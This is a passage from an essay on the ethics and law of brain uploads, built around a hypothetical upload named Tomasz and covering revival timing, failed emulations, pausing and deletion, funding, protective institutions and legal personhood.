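On these invented figures, the charity should wait 50 years but not 100. The case for waiting is stronger than the table shows, because an unsound upload might suffer, whereas a stored brain doesn't. The charity could reduce the risk of loss by scanning the brain now and keeping copies of the file in several places, but Tomasz would then be limited to what today's scanner recorded.

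Even an upload that works properly could be woken into danger. If the law allowed slavery, or a war was likely to put the computers of the charity holding the mind in enemy hands, leaving the mind in storage would be safer. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and confiscations kept their historical frequency but happened at digital speed, a normal human lifespan would include far too many of them to survive.

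Tomasz also needs somebody to meet him. If everyone he knew is dead, the charity could wake him together with his wife, if it holds her brain too, or find descendants who want to know him. A holder that can offer only an empty simulation should not wake him yet.

### When the first attempts go wrong

The first uploads would probably be the most flawed. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," Sandberg says in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants engineered by scientists to have mental deficits. He argued that no ethics committee would approve such an experiment on children, and that the machines would have no representative on any committee.

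Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation, Emma, who goes through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity before she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis. She needs about another million to think coherently. Emma starts as an average of thousands of brains, so a model of one person might need far fewer attempts, though nobody knows how many.

Bradley and Saad argue that a developer's eventual success does not make up for the failures, because benefits to one person do not repair a wrong to another. A thief, for example, cannot make amends by giving a generous present to a stranger. Their argument is convincing if each failed version is a separate person, but if all the versions are Tomasz, the failures look more like painful stages of his treatment, and he at least gains from the result.

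Suppose a dead man's upload wakes impaired. It recognises his wife in photographs but cannot follow a whole sentence, and it is often frightened. Sandberg told Live Science that people would have a duty to take care of brain-damaged emulations and might not be allowed to switch them off. He was unsure whether researchers could store such an emulation while they tried to make a better one.

A charity that holds a frightened, impaired upload should repair it rather than replace it when it can. In a repair, technicians correct the upload's saved state, so the mind that was frightened gets better. In a replacement, they start again from the original scan with better settings. The new upload may be healthy, but if it is a different person, the old one gains nothing. Whether it is a different person depends on which theory of identity is true, and nobody can be sure of that.

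If a repair is decades away and the charity can't relieve the fear, pausing the upload is better than letting it suffer or deleting it. If it has moments of pleasure and wants company, the charity should keep it running and look after it, as a family would look after a relative who has had a stroke. A guardian who gains nothing from either choice should decide, because the charity will be tempted to pause an upload that is merely expensive or embarrassing.

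The charity also has to choose whom to upload first. Those it uploads early will bear risks that benefit the others, so it should begin with people who said while alive that they would accept an early attempt. It would be unfair to begin with those who have no relatives to complain.

### What a running upload needs

Even a healthy upload would be unusually easy to harm, for reasons Sandberg lists in a passage Chomanski quotes. Anyone with access to the computer could erase the upload or alter its mind. The upload might have no control over the hardware that keeps it alive, and someone could copy it without its knowledge.

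In 2010, a writer for Gizmodo drew up a list of rights for human-like emulations. It included rights not to be shut down, experimented on or edited against one's will, a right to privacy, and full access to one's own source code. That access could be dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone might change his motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and that his new motives might make him unwilling to change back. They suggest letting an earlier saved state of the same mind watch the effects and approve or veto the change. Tomasz's earlier state might well object if it saw that he had edited out his grief for his wife and no longer looked at her photographs. But the veto should have limits, since people are entitled to change.

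The charity could search Tomasz's memories as easily as it searches its accounts. Sandberg proposes strict privacy protection and suggests that encrypted simulation might help. Like a doctor examining a patient, a technician may need to look at part of an upload's mind to treat a fault, but should ask first and look no further than necessary.

*A workable speed.* Sandberg asks whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can deal with the rest of society. At a tenth of human speed, Tomasz would experience an hour's telephone call with a great-granddaughter as six minutes, and she would seem to speak ten times too fast. At 1,000 times human speed, he would wait nearly 17 minutes whenever she paused for a second. He therefore has a good claim to run at human speed when he wants to talk to living people, but no similar claim to run faster than they do at the charity's expense.

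*Contact.* The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules of 2015 forbid keeping a prisoner in solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row. An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would pass that limit in under 22 minutes. Any rule against isolating uploads must therefore use the time the upload experiences rather than clock time.

*A way to leave.* Tomasz could leave the charity by asking it to send his files to another host. Moving a file normally leaves a copy behind, so the charity would have to pause him, send the saved state, confirm that it had arrived and then erase its own copy without restarting it. If it secretly kept the copy, it could start a second Tomasz who had not left. The right to leave would also be useless if no other host would take him, so a state would need to provide a host of last resort.

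In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that people would probably owe human-grade artificial minds more than they owe human strangers. In a passage Chomanski quotes, they say that the manager of a simulated world has "the obligations of a god" towards the minds in it, because he controls them and their surroundings. Such control is also a good reason to hold a later owner responsible. Someone who bought the charity's computers would not have created Tomasz but would have just as much power over him.

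### Pausing and deleting

A paused upload feels nothing, but it loses time with the people it knows as they grow older. A holder should therefore pause an upload only with its agreement, or in an emergency such as a fire or unbearable pain. The holder should also set a restart date and name someone responsible for the restart. If a pause is indefinite and nobody is responsible for ending it, it could easily become permanent, and the upload would be dead without anyone having to admit it.

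In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson suggests that deleting the last copy of an emulated brain might be murder, while deleting one that can be restored from a backup is at worst like damaging property. The distinction is useful, but "property damage" is too mild a term when the backup is years old or nobody intends to run it.

Not every saved state has a claim to be run. An upload that saved itself every five minutes would produce 105,120 files a year, and no society could give each of them a life. While Tomasz is running, his backups matter because they protect him. If he is destroyed, his latest backup becomes his only way to continue, and the charity should start it.

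Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the final state of advanced AI systems whenever somebody ends a run, so that people can revive them later. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on this, which would be £4 a year for an upload that costs £4,000 a year to run. If storage is too expensive, they suggest keeping enough inputs and random numbers to recreate the final state exactly. This would be a bad way to save money on a conscious upload, because to recreate Tomasz's final state, the charity would have to run him through the same life again, including every night he was frightened.

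Deleting the last copy of an upload ends any chance that it will live on, so a holder should treat the deletion as a death. Feygin and colleagues ask whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped working on its project because it no longer saw the project's value. It would be wrong, just as it would be wrong for an employer to kill someone who resigns. The holder could fairly stop providing a fast computer and a project budget, but would still owe the upload a way to go on living.

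### A request to be erased

An upload might want to be erased. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), a hacker called Case works with a recording of his dead teacher, McCoy Pauley. The recording can talk and break into computer systems, but it cannot change, and it remembers nothing from one session to the next unless Case connects it to extra memory. It agrees to help him with a robbery and asks him to erase it afterwards.

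The recording of Pauley doubts that it is really a mind. If it feels nothing, Case may still have a reason to erase it, because Pauley might have hated being kept as a burglar's tool. If it is conscious, its request to be erased is a request to die, and Case is the wrong person to judge that request because he needs the recording to keep working. He is also trading the erasure for its help. If it would rather not exist, he ought not to make it finish a robbery first.

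Doctors usually want to know that a request to die is settled. Oregon's 1994 law on assisted dying, for instance, required two spoken requests at least 15 days apart. That test would not work on Pauley's recording. If Case started it a hundred times from the same state, it might ask for erasure every time, but that would not show that the wish had lasted. Case could give it enough memory to think the question over, although it might reasonably resent being kept running for that purpose.

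An ordinary upload can form memories, so it can reconsider. Suppose Tomasz asks the charity to erase him. Someone independent should first find out whether he is in pain, lonely or bored, and offer to change what can be changed. He should be able to try another host, a slower speed or a long pause. If he still wants to be erased after what he experiences as months, the charity should respect his decision. Keeping him running would make him a prisoner, which is worse because he might live for thousands of years.

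A pause would leave open the chance that Tomasz will one day be glad to return. But he could fairly refuse it if he fears that a thief or a future owner will start him again. To honour his request, the charity would have to delete his backups and the original scan as well.

The request would be harder to satisfy if a second upload of Tomasz wanted to live. The first upload could not order its deletion, because he has no right to end its life. The charity could still erase him and the scan, since the second upload has its own saved states and doesn't need the scan to survive.

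### Paying for minds that do not die

Running an upload that never dies at human speed would cost £4,000 a year forever. If money earned 2 per cent a year above inflation, a fund of £200,000 would cover this indefinitely. A fund of £4,000 would earn £80 a year, enough to run Tomasz at a fiftieth of human speed, so he would experience about a week in each calendar year.

A holder should set aside £200,000 before it starts an upload. Otherwise, it could create someone, go bankrupt and leave strangers to decide whether that person should continue. This is a lot to demand, and the rule would keep some people in storage, but delaying a life is better than beginning one that nobody has arranged to support. If the fund later falls short, the holder can slow the upload down or, with the upload's agreement, pause it.

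The public could guarantee a minimum level of support for uploads whose funds disappear. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction in the short run. If one supported upload copied itself every year, and each copy did the same, there would be 1,024 after ten years, at a cost of about £4.1 million a year. An upload's right to continue should therefore not include an unlimited right to create more uploads at public expense.

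### Who would protect them?

Chomanski starts from a definition of vulnerability by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. *B* is vulnerable to *A* if:

1. *B* lacks something it needs in order to flourish.
2. *B* can get it only from *A*.
3. *A* is free to withhold it.

Chomanski adds that *B* is less vulnerable if more independent people can supply what *B* needs, if the need is less important, or if *A* has less freedom to refuse. Tomasz needs a computer to stay alive, only the charity runs one for him, and the charity can switch it off. People also depend on friends and pilots, but usually by choice, and they seldom need a friend to survive. Tomasz would have an adult's mind but be as dependent as a small child, perhaps for ever.

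To ask whether anyone may create such a being, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop into a child. The genie will implant a device in the child that can change the child's personality or kill the child, and only a man named Balthasar will control it. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it if everyone always acted justly. But both would act wrongly in a world where people are selfish and often enjoy cruelty, and inspectors couldn't help there because they would be cruel too.

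Real people are somewhere in between, mostly self-interested but not depraved. Chomanski concludes that whether Balthasar may accept in the real world is unclear and depends largely on what others can be expected to do with their power. He therefore thinks protecting uploads depends more on designing institutions than on individual virtue.

In the analogy, nobody can remove the genie's device, but a law could give an upload control of its own hardware, as Sandberg proposes. Chomanski replies that the people who enforced that law would be no more trustworthy than the holders. He has similar doubts about other central authorities. Interest groups might capture a licensing board. Several studies have found that child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. He also doubts that voters would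 take the trouble to hold officials to account.

Chomanski prefers to protect uploads through competition. Uploads that earned money could pay firms to protect them and switch firms if the service was poor. They could also choose their citizenship, so states would compete for their taxes. Each firm would look for badly treated uploads because they would be potential customers. Chomanski calls this a sketch and concludes only that people should be more optimistic about many competing institutions than about a single authority.

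The sketch works best for an upload that is already fairly safe. Tomasz earns nothing, and an upload on subsistence pay could afford little protection. A holder could also pause an upload before it changed firms, or bribe the firm to ignore abuse. The weak evidence for public child protection doesn't show that private companies would do better. However, Chomanski also suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of the damages, which would give them a reason to look for abuse. The same arrangement would help Tomasz if he woke impaired.

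None of this helps an upload that nobody knows about. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers. Otherwise, somebody could create, imprison and kill a mind without outsiders noticing. They propose something like child protective services. Their forgetful digital inspectors could run on published code so that anyone could check how they worked.

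A state that could look inside every computer would be dangerous, particularly to uploads, whose private thoughts it could read. Limiting inspections would reduce that danger. Inspectors could leave home computers alone as long as a human upload needed a large data centre. Chomanski suggests that protection firms might find hidden laboratories by monitoring energy use, and public inspectors could do the same before asking to see any files. But Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that encryption might hide what a computer was doing even from an honest inspector.

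They also hold that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. The comparison is right once a thief runs the copy, because somebody is then in the thief's power. If the thief only stores the file, nobody is a prisoner yet, but the theft has invaded the upload's privacy and endangered any copy that is run later. The difference from ordinary piracy would matter most after an arrest. Police normally destroy counterfeit goods, but if they found 1,000 stolen copies of Tomasz running in a warehouse, the copies would be victims who needed somewhere to live.

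Security would also affect how openly scientists should work. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that publishing methods and software would make emulation safer if the computers could be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they could not. They tentatively favour openness. Even if scientists publish their methods, the scans of particular people should stay private.

### Property, data or person?

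Current law would probably treat Tomasz as dead, and his remains and data as belonging in various ways to somebody else. Common-law courts traditionally hold that nobody owns a corpse, but they allow exceptions. In *Doodeward v Spence* (1908), the High Court of Australia let a showman recover a preserved stillborn child from the police because someone had applied skill to the body and changed its character. A storage company could make a similar argument about a preserved brain.

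The scan would be data, which the charity would control through contracts, confidentiality and ownership of the computers. Laws on digital replicas would at most protect Tomasz's voice and likeness. When the charity started the upload, a court would probably regard it as software running on the charity's machine. The upload could claim to be Tomasz, but his death certificate would be evidence against that claim.

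Bans on slavery might not protect uploads at first. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the condition of "a person" over whom someone exercises the powers of ownership. In 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a case brought for five captive killer whales, holding that the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans slavery, protects only persons. An upload would therefore have to persuade a court that it was a person. It would have a better argument than the whales, because it could speak for itself and remember a human life. The holder could not defeat that argument just by showing that the law classed the upload as property, because American law had also classed the people freed by the amendment as property.

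Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising artificial intelligence as a legal person. A court in either state would have to decide whether a model of a human brain counts as artificial intelligence.

An upload might get some legal powers through a company. *Human Indignity* (2018) discusses legal entities that algorithms control. In some places a person can form an entity in an hour for as little as $70. If copies of an algorithm-run entity exist in three jurisdictions, each is a separate legal person. The paper treats this mainly as a threat to human dignity, because such entities might make money by unscrupulous means. It also foresees people using algorithms to influence the world after they die.

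A company could help Tomasz by owning the computer he runs on, signing contracts and suing thieves. But these powers would protect the company's property, not his mind. Someone who gained control of the company could switch him off without harming anyone the law recognised. A holder could also set up the same kind of company for an imitation that felt nothing, so the company's existence would not be evidence that there was anyone to protect.

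Legislators could give uploads some protection before deciding whether they are full legal persons. They could ban torturing, secretly copying or permanently deleting an upload. They could also let courts appoint guardians to sue on an upload's behalf, as courts already do for children and for adults who cannot represent themselves. An upload like Tomasz, who can explain what he wants, should be able to choose his own lawyer and dismiss a guardian who does not listen to him.
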